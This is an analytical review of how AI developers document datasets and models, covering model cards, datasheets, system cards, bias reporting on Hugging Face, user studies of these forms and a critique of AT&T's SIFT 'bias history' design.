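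Chakraborti and colleagues also looked more closely at 7,902 of the models, controlling for differences such as model size and team size. Developers who reported an evaluation were much more likely to document risks. Yet among 789 models entered in Hugging Face's main leaderboard for language models, those with higher scores were less likely to have risk documentation. The researchers attribute this to competitive incentives. That is plausible, because the leaderboard rewarded accuracy and gave no credit for disclosing weaknesses, but the data show only a correlation.

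### What the cards say about bias

Pepe, Nardone and colleagues (2024), in *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?*, read 389 model cards for what they said about bias and found that only 72 (18%) described a possible bias. They collected the data in February 2023 from the most-downloaded models for each type of task, such as language, audio or vision. Two people judged each card separately, and their verdicts agreed closely.

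The paper gives that figure a margin of error of five percentage points, but the formula assumes a random sample, and this was a sample of popular models. The share for the whole platform was probably lower. But 62 of the 389 models were for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and none of their cards mentioned bias. Without them, the share rises to 22%. The paper lists 317 models under "No Bias", which means only that their cards didn't mention any.

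Gender was the most common subject, in 32 cards, followed by offensive language in 21, bias about occupations and social groups in 18, and race in 17. Only one card mentioned foreign accents. Thirteen cards covered both gender and race, but not necessarily Black women in particular. The card for the language model DistilBERT did, showing the jobs that the model predicted for Black women.

The statements varied greatly in usefulness. A good one came from the card for a version of DistilBERT that labels sentences as positive or negative. Its developers had tried the sentence "This film was filmed in COUNTRY" with different countries. The model gave the sentence a 0.89 probability of being positive when the country was France and 0.08 when it was Afghanistan. A reader learns what the problem is and how large it can be, and can repeat the test in a minute.

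The card for Whisper-medium, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, warned of higher error rates "across speakers of different genders, races, ages, or other demographic criteria". The warning doesn't identify the groups that fare worse or quantify the difference. A developer who wants to transcribe calls from elderly customers still has to test the model on elderly speakers.

The card for OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, was even worse. Its only statement on bias was that "OPT-175B has limitations in terms of bias and safety". OPT-175B is a different model in the same family, with 1,400 times as many parameters. The statement may well be true of both, but readers can't tell whether Meta had checked the small one.

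Dataset cards also mix specific findings with generic warnings. In Yang's examples, one card reported that women made up less than half of the speakers in most languages, a skew that a developer can correct for. Another warned that readers "might" encounter the social biases of the time, which would be true of almost any old text.

Many limitations sections seem intended to protect the developer. Liang and colleagues used software to sort the sentences in these sections by subject. In the cards of the 100 most-downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was not intended for production. About half discussed limitations of the data, a category that includes bias. A capacitor's datasheet also protects its maker, but it gives exact limits, which a warning like "not for production" does not.

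The figures are higher in more recent studies. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, December 2025) examined a varied set of 100 Hugging Face model cards and classed each subject as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. About 60% of the cards addressed bias and fairness, though often superficially, while more than 90% covered the model's architecture. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, so a program that looked for one standard heading would miss most of the content.

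Pepe's 18% and this 60% come from different samples, and Mamirov and colleagues counted even passing mentions, so the two figures don't show that attention to bias tripled.

Chae and colleagues searched the cards of their 500 popular models for keywords. They found safety-related fields in 376 (75%), but only 183 (37%) contained a word from their harmful-bias list. The list consisted of "bias", "non-representative" and words beginning with "homogeniz", "amplif", "exacerbat", "disparit" or "discriminat".

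Using a word list like this to count cards produces both false positives and false negatives. "Bias" is also the name of a number that a neural network adds in its calculations, so a purely technical card could count. So could a card whose developers wrote that they hadn't tested for bias at all. A card with a table of error rates for women and men wouldn't count if it used none of the listed words.

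Comparisons between subjects are even less reliable, because some of the keyword lists include general terms. The same study counted 256 cards as mentioning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, more than it counted for bias. However, the list for those risks includes every word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that describes a model's reasoning capabilities is counted. The list for information security, which matched the most cards (288), also includes "capabilities", along with "availability".

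Company habits also affect the totals. Meta's and Google's cards tended to contain many of the keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Qwen accounted for 96 of the 500 models, so a change to Alibaba's standard text could shift the overall percentage considerably.

Chae and colleagues did notice that many of the safety statements conveyed little. Developers often wrote that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining what they had tested or how it had failed. The study's proposed replacement, a "safety card", has boxes to tick for tests of demographic bias and stereotypes, and spaces for the benchmark and key findings. It would improve on a bare disclaimer, but it has no space for results by group.

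The most common omission from completed cards is results broken down by group. Liang's team found that evaluation sections tended to give scores only for whole test sets, but didn't count the cards that broke them down. The closest thing to a count is Toma and colleagues' much smaller study, in which even long cards for well-known models rarely covered intersectional groups.

### Whether a better card brings more users

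Developers might write fuller cards if doing so attracted users. In *What do we know about Hugging Face?*, Jones, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found a strong correlation between how well a model is documented and how popular it is. Chae and colleagues found practically none. In their data, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related keywords in a card.

These findings can be reconciled. All of Chae's models were among the 500 most popular, and almost all had cards. A comparison within that group can't show the difference between well-known and obscure models, where Liang and Yang saw the largest contrasts. Counting keywords is also a poor measure of quality.

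A correlation can't show whether good cards attract users or popular models attract people willing to write cards. To investigate, Liang and colleagues ran an experiment on 42 of the 5,000 most-downloaded models, each of which had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A team member who worked at Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each model. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write.

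The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. For each model, they compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, and they did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. The estimated effect is a difference between two differences:

effect = change in downloads of models with new cards − change in downloads of the other models

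Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups, such as a busy month on the platform.

In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for the models with new cards and by 2.4% for the others, so the new cards made no visible difference. In the second batch, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval: 10.6% to 47.5%), while the others showed no significant change.

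Chance is a likelier explanation for the difference between the two batches than the Thanksgiving holiday, which Liang's team suggest may have hidden an effect in the first. The second batch had only 16 models, so a few that happened to become popular could have raised its average a lot. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the holiday should have reduced downloads of the comparison models too.

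The paper's summary that adding cards is "moderately correlated" with more downloads is generous, because only the smaller of the two batches showed an effect. More downloads also wouldn't show that anyone had read the warnings about bias or acted on them.

The time spent on each card, about 40 minutes, may be the more useful result. One of Google's teams spent 20 hours on a data card, but someone who writes a card in 40 minutes can do little more than gather existing information. Testing a model separately on each group of people takes far longer, and a better template won't shorten that testing.

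### From model card to system card

Mitchell and colleagues' one- or two-page card suits a model with a specific task, such as detecting smiles. The leading AI companies now sell chatbots and agents that do thousands of tasks and combine a model with filters, tools and standing instructions. A system card describes the whole system. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 version that was meant to explain how a complex system worked by describing its architecture. Since then, companies have also used the term "system card" for reports on the tests they ran on a new system.

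These reports grew because newer models have more risks to test for. Unlike a smile detector, they might help someone build a weapon or deceive the person using them. Mamirov and colleagues compared the documentation for five leading companies' models in late 2025 with the original model card and identified what each company emphasised.

| Model | Main subjects of its documentation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Attacks by outside testers, biological and cyber risks, deception, flattery of users, protections around the model |
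| Claude 4.5 (Anthropic) | Risks from agents, alignment, cyber tests, interpretability, cheating on tasks, the model's welfare |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | Training data, architecture, sustainability, safety tests, risks from advanced models |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Environmental footprint, safeguards, critical risks, fine-tuning |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Refusals, resistance to attack, dangerous uses, training data |

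Bias isn't a main subject of the OpenAI, Anthropic or Google cards. The companies may still have covered it, since these brief notes describe only what each card emphasises, and all three have released newer models since. But the emphasis had moved far from that of Mitchell's card, where three of the nine sections (factors, metrics and quantitative analyses) existed mainly to support results by group.

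The scoring system in the same study shows the change in priorities more exactly. Mamirov and colleagues score a model's documentation out of 100 and give the most weight to what they consider critical for safety. Cyber risk is worth 5 points, deception 4, a description of the model's architecture 4, and tests of fairness and bias 3, so a company could omit bias entirely and still score 97.

A smaller share of a longer document can contain just as much information. Three per cent of a hundred-page document is three pages, which is longer than Mitchell's entire proposed card. The kind of bias those pages cover matters more than their length.

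Reuel and colleagues separate stereotypes and other harmful associations from "disparate performance", meaning that a model works less well for some groups. A chatbot shows a stereotype if it assumes a nurse is a woman, and disparate performance if it gives worse medical advice to people who write in African-American English.

BBQ, the only bias test named in Mamirov's scoring system, belongs in the first category. It uses multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Some questions don't give enough information to choose between the people, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model loses marks if it picks the stereotypical person instead. The test is sensible, but it covers groups of people described in the questions, not groups of users. A perfect score therefore wouldn't show that the chatbot served all its users equally well, and equal service is the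 closest equivalent to what Mitchell's card reported for smile detectors.

Results by user group are also harder to obtain for a chatbot. A photograph in a test set can come with a label for the person's age or skin type, but chatbot users seldom state theirs. Developers could still write the same requests in several dialects or languages and compare the quality of the answers. They would then have to decide how to judge quality, and the choice of prompts can change the results, as Vladimirova and colleagues found with their stories and memos.

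Reuel's study is the broadest look at what developers report. Between July and October 2025, the team collected 186 reports that developers had published when releasing models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They assessed both sets on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of data labelers. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias was declining. Outside researchers covered bias and disparate performance more broadly and rigorously.

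The comparison with outsiders is somewhat unfair to the developers. The team found the outside papers partly by searching for each of the seven subjects, so those papers were bound to cover subjects like bias, but it collected the developers' reports regardless of content. Some members of the large research team also disclosed that they had worked on models or evaluations in the study. Neither point explains why developers' coverage of bias would decline over time.

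The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that scores AI developers on how much they disclose, is less informative on this subject. Its May 2024 edition scored 14 models on 100 indicators, from training data to effects after release. Reuel and colleagues point out that it covered risk testing only in broad terms, such as whether a developer had reported an evaluation of unintentional harm. A good overall score therefore isn't evidence that a developer measured errors by group. The index also relied on information the companies supplied, whereas Mamirov and colleagues scored only what their software could find in public, which is closer to what a customer would see.

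Outside evaluations can make up for some of what developers leave out. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test how it handles different dialects, just as Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial gender classifiers without the vendors' help. But outsiders usually begin testing after a model is released, and only the developer can say with authority where the training data came from or who labelled it.

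Reuel's team also interviewed developers about why they disclosed so little. The developers gave such reporting low priority unless it helped people adopt the product or a rule required it.

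## What the forms do for those who write and read them

Completion rates measure how often developers fill in a form, but not whether writing or reading one changes what anyone does. Only a few researchers have watched people use datasheets or model cards, and the closest thing to a proper test is an experiment on readers.

### Engineers with and without a datasheet

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave 23 machine learning engineers, eight of them students, a task with several built-in ethical problems. A chain of jewellery shops wanted software to find faces in its security footage, and later to recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. Boyd deliberately skewed the training data of 171 photographs so that about 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet.

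The engineers thought aloud while they worked on a plan for about 25 minutes. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about the plan and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

| When they first raised an ethical problem | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
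| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The datasheet probably helped, but the numbers are too small to be sure. If the same 11 people would have spoken up unprompted with or without it, a random split would put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time. What people were looking at is better evidence of an effect. Four of the seven were reading the datasheet when they raised their first problem. The other three were looking at the task or the photographs, and three out of the 11 people given a datasheet is close to the rate in the group without one. The one person in the datasheet group who never raised a problem was also the only one who hadn't opened the datasheet.

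Some of the answers that made people think were quite dry. One engineer started thinking about bias while reading how the creators had sampled the photographs. Another had joked through most of the form, but became uncomfortable on reading that nobody had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it. The form's answer to the question about impact was just "no", so even a short answer can be useful if it is true.

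Every engineer without a datasheet could name a problem by the end of the interview. They apparently knew about the issues but didn't think of them, or didn't think them relevant, while working on a technical task. A colleague who asked at the right moment whether there were any problems might achieve much of what a 50-question form does. Boyd suggests asking at irregular intervals, because people start answering "no" out of habit when the question comes up at every meeting.

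Boyd treats noticing a problem, working out its details and deciding what to do as separate activities. The experiment provides much less evidence about the last. Few people made decisions unprompted, so Boyd couldn't compare the groups' decisions. The four people who considered replacing the dataset all had the datasheet, but the only person who considered stopping the project didn't have one. Many worried about privacy, but only two considered doing anything about it.

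Engineers who notice skewed data may still not choose a sensible remedy. One planned to automatically darken the skin in existing photographs. Another considered this but decided against it because facial features differ too. The experiment also didn't require anyone to tell a manager that the data was unusable.

The conditions also favoured the datasheet. Boyd wrote it and openly stated in it that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, which many real datasheets would not disclose. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when engineers in both groups may have been unusually alert to race and policing.

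### Cards that readers could not follow

Boyd's readers understood the document, but some readers in another study did not. *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) tested model cards on 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no formal training in it. The analysts read the card for a version of DistilBERT that labels sentences as positive or negative. Eight of them couldn't correctly explain what the model did. Four took it for a general text classifier, and one thought the training dataset was the model. Three of those who explained it correctly weren't confident.

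The analysts then tried an interactive card with a short summary, plainer language, warnings about small samples and charts of results for groups defined by characteristics such as race. They could also type in their own sentences and see the model's output. Eighteen of the 20 found this version easier to read and understand. The comparison is biased towards the new design, because everyone had already struggled through the ordinary card and watched a demonstration of the interactive one. But many of the features they liked, such as the summary and the warnings, would work just as well on an ordinary page.

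The interactive card helped less with ethical questions. Only four analysts thought that its ethically challenging examples could start a discussion. One analyst took "bias" as a technical term for overfitting (fitting the training data too closely) rather than a reference to discrimination. Another wondered how anyone was supposed to know which uses were unintended. In earlier interviews with ten experts, one described the usual statement, that there is some bias somewhere, as a "cop-out".

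The forms may be more useful to software engineers. In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) found that ten model cards and ten datasheets contained plenty of information that they could rewrite as software requirements, such as the conditions under which a model works. However, they looked for high-quality documents and did the rewriting themselves, so it isn't clear that a busy engineer would do the same.

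### Prompting the people who write the card

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, first checked whether adopting the model card had changed what developers write. They collected 50 cards for popular models on Hugging Face, 24 from the code-sharing site GitHub and 28 from companies. For comparison, they added 30 documents from GitHub that didn't mention model cards.

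One study turned Mitchell and colleagues' model card proposal into 22 yes/no questions. The questions cover only whether information is present, because raters had disagreed too much about its quality. Eighteen of the 22 kinds of information appeared in fewer than half of the 132 documents. About 32% of the documents listed uses to avoid and 35% discussed ethics or bias at all, but fewer than 10% described how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem, and fewer than 10% gave measurements.

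On average, the Hugging Face cards contained about as much of the recommended information as the comparison documents, which never mentioned model cards, so calling a page a "model card" evidently made very little difference to what it contained. Only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias.

Cards from companies and GitHub were fuller, but that doesn't show that the form made them so. The GitHub developers had chosen to use it, and people who choose a documentation form are probably already keener on documentation. Cards from both groups could still be shallow. One company wrote that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data, but didn't explain whether anyone had checked for proxy features or tested the result.

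Bhat and colleagues concluded that developers needed help while they were building the model, and made a tool called DocML. It works inside a computational notebook, a document in which data scientists mix code, results and notes. A panel beside the code lists the sections of a model card. When users point at a section title, they see a description of what belongs there and links to good examples. The tool also warns them about empty sections when they export the card. Users can link each section to the code it describes, so a reviewer can check, for instance, the account of data cleaning against the code that did it.

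Sixteen people who had built and shared models took part in a test of the idea, eight with DocML and eight without. They first had to choose between two models and complete a poor model card, which contradicted the code in three places. They then had to build a new model and update the card. They had about 20 minutes for each task.

| Result | With DocML | Without DocML |
|---|---|---|
| People who added something about ethics | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
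| Contradictions corrected, all participants together | 9 of 24 | 10 of 24 |

The ethics result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. If the same three people would have written about ethics without DocML, a random split would still put all three in the DocML group one time in ten. One of them also had a technical problem and couldn't open DocML until the end of the second task. Of the seven people who had the tool throughout, two wrote about ethics. One described how the model might affect two particular groups, while the other only noted that it used race and ethnicity.

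DocML didn't help people correct the card. In the DocML group, seven people fixed one contradiction each, and the only person who fixed two couldn't open the tool. The links to the code saved people a lot of scrolling, so they may still be worthwhile in a larger project.

Six of the eight people in the DocML group read the section descriptions, while nearly everyone in the other group concentrated on algorithms and test results. Prompts could plausibly work this way. But Bhat and colleagues had just told both groups about model cards, and they acknowledge that a short laboratory session can't show whether prompts keep working once the novelty wears off.

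### Why the answers are thin

In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues asked 14 people at one large technology company to answer the datasheet questions for a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed them before and after. Only one of the 11 completed forms they analysed had detailed answers throughout. Many participants wrote only "Yes" when asked whether older versions of the dataset would remain available and, if so, how.

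The participants generally thought documentation was useful, but their employer didn't reward them for writing it. One, whose job was to ship products, said, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." They would have put in more effort if a completed form had sped up internal approvals. One team had started writing its own short datasheets after it couldn't use a valuable dataset because the provenance records were missing.

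No one was clearly responsible for the answers. People who trained models often didn't know how others had collected the data, while people closer to the data's source couldn't explain how others had processed or labelled it. They could have asked a colleague, but only one person did, to confirm a single answer. The others often left questions blank or wrote that they were unsure.

Filling in a form late makes this worse, because the people who made the early choices may have moved on. Bhat and colleagues cite interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, where teams had lost track of important decisions about their models because documentation was missing. Some datasets also have no natural end. Ten of Heger's 14 participants chose one that was still growing, although the researchers had wanted fixed datasets. One participant didn't know what collection period to give for data the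 company had been gathering since it was founded.

Most participants wrote for themselves rather than for a stranger, leaving terms and tools unexplained. They were mainly interested in whether company policy allowed them to use a dataset, not in what could go wrong if they did. They didn't connect the questions with fairness or other aspects of responsible AI until the interviewers prompted them, sometimes more than once. Five answered with some version of "no" when asked whether there were tasks the dataset should not be used for.

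This is the most worrying finding for records of bias, because someone who thinks a form is about permission has little reason to think hard about unfair treatment. Heger and colleagues propose more direct prompts. For example, a creator who reports that a dataset identifies demographic groups could be asked whether the groups' shares of the data will lead to unequal error rates, and shown how to test for them.

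The exercise was more demanding than normal use because participants got every question at once, in a 15-page Word document, with no guidance on when to answer each one. Heger and colleagues stress that it was not an evaluation of datasheets. The exercise is better evidence about the participants' habits and incentives than about the form.

Legal caution matters more when outsiders will read the answers. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who worked for AI vendors and ten in the public sector about a form with 23 open questions that American public bodies send to vendors. They also read 39 completed forms. Vendors held back because of legal risk, competitors, uncertainty about how readers would interpret an answer, and the lack of any reward for detail. Officials wanted to use the form to assess risks, and a frank account of who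 gets worse results would help them, but vendors often treated the form as marketing, which makes such an account awkward to give. Kuehnert and colleagues still think the form is a good way to start a conversation, as long as officials don't rely on it alone.

Fear of blame can also be a reason to write things down. One of Heger's participants hoped datasheets would make engineers less afraid of facing a disciplinary committee over a mistake with data.

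Better templates won't do much for people who think documentation is irrelevant. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers joined a technology organisation's meetings and interviewed its staff, intending to improve templates, checklists and audits. They found that the staff's resistance to using such tools was the more pressing problem. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) suggests similar barriers, including lack of awareness and interest, but infers them from documents and calls for research on what practitioners think.

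Companies have changed somewhat since Heger's interviews in 2020. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of studies, finds that documentation and other responsible AI tools are increasingly common and that the work has become more routine. But practitioners often still lack the training and organisational support to do it well, and the tools often don't fit their product or way of working.

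### From a better form to less harm

None of these researchers measured whether documentation reduced harm to anyone. Boyd's engineers went no further than making a plan, and Bhat's participants no further than writing a model card. For a datasheet to help the darker-skinned women whom a face detector misses, the dataset's creator has to disclose the skew in the data and an engineer has to notice it. The engineer then has to find a remedy and a manager who will pay for it, and the new model has to make fewer errors on those women's faces.

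The best evidence that publishing error rates can lead to improvement comes from outside audits. Vendors narrowed the gaps in their error rates after Gender Shades, and Crisan and colleagues cite research in which public audits reduced bias at the companies they targeted, compared with other companies. But a company that writes its own model card faces neither the embarrassing publicity of an audit nor a measurement it didn't control.

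Documentation could make matters worse by reassuring people too easily. One engineer in Boyd's study took the datasheet's existence as a sign that someone had already discussed the concerns, but then read it critically. Two analysts in Crisan's study feared that more guidance on ethics would create a false sense of security.

A direct test would be expensive but simple. Researchers could recruit many teams, give datasheets to half of them, have every team build a face detector, and compare the detectors' error rates for each group of people on the same set of photographs.

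## A step-by-step bias history inside a company

Datasheets and model cards describe finished work, so a team starting a similar project can't learn from them which remedies an earlier team tried or why it abandoned one. In *Towards Integrating Fairness Transparently in Industrial Applications* (2020), Dodwell, Flynn and three colleagues at AT&T Labs, part of the American telecoms company, proposed that companies record this as they work. They called their design SIFT (System to Integrate Fairness Transparently) and its central record a "bias history".

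This vision paper sets out a design and illustrates it with two imaginary projects on partly simulated data. It doesn't report a trial with real teams.

The idea for the bias history came from computer security. Antivirus programs such as ClamAV use a shared database of "signatures" that describe how to detect known attacks, so one user's experience of an attack helps protect the others. Dodwell and colleagues wanted a company to store its experience of bias in a similar way. They cite datasheets and model cards as possible sources of information for SIFT, not as the inspiration for the bias history.

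### Four kinds of record

SIFT keeps four kinds of record, which the paper calls classes.

- The project record holds the project's name, a description of its aims, the location of its data, and links to similar projects and to earlier versions of the same one.
- The data record lists the model's inputs, the outcome it should predict and the sensitive attributes. It also has a place for sparse groups (those with too few examples), proxy features, and marginalised groups (those that get the favourable outcome less often in the data).
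- The model history holds what someone would need to rebuild each version of the model, such as which rows of data the team used for training, along with the model's accuracy.
- The bias history lists the bias checks, mitigations and decisions in order.

Each entry in the bias history has seven fields.

| Field | What goes in it |
|---|---|
| Step | The entry's place in the sequence |
| Pipeline | The phase of the project, such as "Pre-model" |
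| Bias features | The sensitive attributes under consideration |
| Bias detection function | The name of the program that checked for bias |
| Bias mitigation function | The name of the program that tried to reduce it |
| Mitigation success status | Whether the mitigation worked |
| Details | Anything else, such as results or the action the team took |

Teams can leave fields empty. An entry about a decision to keep a proxy feature, for example, needs no mitigation function.

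A program adds an entry by calling a function that appends a blank one, numbers it one higher than the last, and fills in the values it receives. The function ignores any value whose name isn't one of the seven, so a team that tried to add a date would lose it without warning. A second function adds information to an existing entry. Its only visible safeguard is rejecting step numbers beyond the end of the list, so someone could apparently alter step 2 after step 5 was recorded and leave no trace. This is a serious flaw in a record meant to hold people accountable, but it is easy to fix.

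### Which human decisions go in the log

Every project starts with an information-gathering phase. If the model is already in use, the team then goes straight to the outcome-involved phase. Otherwise, the team goes through the pre-model and model-involved phases. The paper calls these phases pipelines and marks which of their stages need a person and which add to the bias history.

| Pipeline | Main checks | Human decisions to log | Human decisions not marked for logging |
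|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Search for similar past projects | Choice of sensitive attributes, risk assessment | Whether the past projects really are similar |
| Pre-model | Sparse groups, proxy features, marginalised groups | Whether to drop proxy features, risk assessment | How to prepare the data, whether to get more |
| Model-involved | Bias before and after training | Risk assessment | None |
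| Outcome-involved | Changes in the data since training, bias in the model's outputs | Risk assessment | Whether to retrain the model |

Of the 25 stages, 18 add to the bias history and 10 need a person, but only 6 do both. The history oddly omits the decisions to collect more data and to retrain, which are common responses to bias. But the first example project logs a decision to collect more data, so the omission may be an oversight.

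In a risk assessment, the team decides whether to continue, given what it has learned so far. It weighs legal and contractual limits, the effect on customers, and possible damage to the company's brand. Dodwell and colleagues also consider the choice of bias metric and its threshold worth recording.

To help teams with these decisions, specialists in law, privacy, compliance, human resources and public relations would each write a "Human Oversight Guide". They would start from 14 questions, such as which laws apply to the data, which fairness metrics and thresholds are standard, and whether proxy features are ever acceptable. SIFT would show the relevant answers at each stage, and teams would contact the specialist only if they needed more.

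The guidance is one of the better ideas in the design. It would arrive while the team was making the decision, and most companies have far fewer lawyers than projects. Many of the engineers in Boyd's experiment could name an ethical problem when asked but hadn't thought of one while working. A prompt at the right stage could help, though teams may stop reading it once it becomes familiar.

### The disparate impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

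Both example projects use the disparate impact ratio, which measures unequal outcomes:

disparate impact ratio = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = r)

Here Ŷ = 1 is the favourable outcome, a is the group being examined and r is the reference group. If 30% of women and 40% of men get a discount, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The imaginary company accepts ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 for marketing projects and treats anything outside that range as bias.

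The lower limit matches the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four American federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Department of Justice, adopted in 1978 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). The rule compares the rates at which an employer selects applicants from each race, sex or ethnic group. If a group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. It isn't proof of unlawful discrimination, because the employer can still defend the procedure as related to the job.

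The four-fifths rule compares each group with the most successful group, so the ratio can't exceed 1 and the rule needs no upper limit. SIFT's range does need one, because its reference group may do worse than the group being compared. The upper limit equivalent to 0.8 is 1/0.8, or 1.25, rather than the 1.2 that SIFT uses.

The mismatch matters for ratios between 0.80 and 0.83. Suppose a model offers a discount to 41% of single customers and 50% of married ones. The ratio is 0.82 if married customers are the reference group, so the model passes, but 1.22 if single customers are, so it fails. The bias history has no field for the reference group.

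The Guidelines also required employers whose selection process had an adverse impact to document a study showing that the process was valid. The documentation had to include between 19 and 34 "essential" items, depending on the type of study. That count comes from *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion in which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel considers the requirements absurdly burdensome. Structured records about unequal outcomes are therefore decades older than datasheets, at least in American hiring.

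In the same opinion, dated 9 June 2026, the Office concluded that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations. The EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind the Guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

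The dispute affects the value of a bias history as well as the choice of threshold. Dodwell and colleagues expect the record to help a company defend what it did about bias. But the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral-looking change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an entry showing that an employer changed a hiring model because of a ratio could be evidence against the employer. The opinion covers employment rather than discounts and isn't a court ruling, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a team to record less.

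### The first project stops early

In the paper's example, a company wants to offer discounts to customers who are likely to adopt a new service early. It surveys a small sample of customers and trains a model to predict their answers from marketing data, which it has for all its customers.

Team A searches for similar projects, talks to the people who worked on them, and chooses marital status, race and sex as the sensitive attributes. It consults the legal and compliance departments and decides there is enough risk of bias to continue with SIFT. A program then checks whether every group makes up at least 10% of the sample. Non-white customers make up only 5%, so the team decides to collect more data and ends the project.

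The log has three entries. The first records the decision to continue with SIFT, the second names the program that checked the sample and adds "Get additional data", and the third closes the project. The second entry lists all three sensitive attributes but doesn't identify the group that was too small or include the 5% or 10% figure. A later team could look in the data record, which has a place for sparse groups, but someone with only the bias history wouldn't know which customers to survey.

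### The second project reaches deployment

Six months later, Team B starts again with data from a new survey. It finds Team A's project in the database and copies its sensitive attributes and its standard sequence of checks. The paper gives this log for the second project.

| Step | Pipeline | Bias features | Detection function | Mitigation function | Success | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
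| 0 | Information gathering | | | | | Risk assessment indicates project should proceed through SIFT. |
| 1 | Pre-model | Sex, race, marital status | computeSampProportion | | | No sparse groups detected. |
| 2 | Pre-model | Sex, race, marital status | computeChiSqTest | | | No proxy features detected. |
| 3 | Pre-model | Sex, race, marital status | computeDispImpact | | | No marginalized groups detected. |
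| 4 | Model-involved | Sex, race, marital status | computeDispImpact | adversarialDebiasing | TRUE | Bias detected in model outcome. In-processing strategy implemented. |
| 5 | Exit SIFT | | | | | Project scheduled for deployment and added to project database. |

The measurements behind steps 3 and 4 are in a separate table in the paper.

| Disparate impact ratio | Sex | Race | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|
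| In the survey data | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| In the first model | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| After debiasing | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

All three ratios in the survey data were within the accepted range. But the first model widened the gap between the sexes, lowering that ratio from 0.84 to 0.79, just outside the range, so Team B applied adversarial debiasing. This technique trains a second model to guess a sensitive attribute from the first model's predictions, and adjusts the first model to make guessing harder while keeping its predictions as accurate as possible. It is a form of "in-processing", which means reducing bias during training. Pre-processing changes the data before training, and post-processing changes the model's outputs afterwards.

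The debiased model's ratio for sex was 0.88, and its accuracy fell from 77.6% to 76.2%. Team B had set aside half of the 45,222 people for testing, so the drop meant roughly 300 more wrong predictions. Some loss was likely, because the new model's predictions were more equal between the sexes than the survey answers were. Dodwell and colleagues call the loss minimal, and in their story the legal and compliance departments confirm that the team has dealt with the bias.

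This is a reasonable trade for a discount, but the evidence is weaker than it appears in the log. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and 0.79 is so close to the limit that another random split of the data might have produced a pass. The paper also measures bias only as unequal outcomes. It doesn't report accuracy by group, so the debiased model could still be wrong more often about one sex than the other.

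The ratio for marital status hardly changed. The first model's ratio of 0.82 would have been 1.22 with the two groups swapped, which is outside the company's range. Whether the company found bias by marital status therefore depended on which group it put in the denominator, and the paper doesn't identify that group.

### The proxy features that nobody reported

Step 2 of the log reads "No proxy features detected", but Dodwell and colleagues had built five proxy features into the data themselves. They took people's age, income, sex, race and marital status from the UCI Adult dataset, a public collection based on US census records. They then simulated 50 yes/no features to stand for the segments into which marketers sort consumers. For five of these, the probability of a "yes" was

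p = exp(−1 + m + s) / (1 + exp(−1 + m + s)),

where m is 1 for married people and 0 for single people, and s is 1 for men and 0 for women. The formula gives 27% for single women, 50% for married women and single men, and 73% for married men.

Team B checked for proxies by running a chi-square test on each pair of one sensitive attribute and one other feature. The test compares the observed counts with those expected if the two were unrelated. To limit false alarms, the team divided a common significance threshold, 0.01, by the number of other features, which gives about 0.0002.

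That threshold is strict, but the five features should have failed the test easily. Among people of the same marital status, men were 23 percentage points more likely than women to have each of them. The men in the dataset were also more often married, which widens the gap. Chance can't plausibly produce such a difference among 45,222 people.

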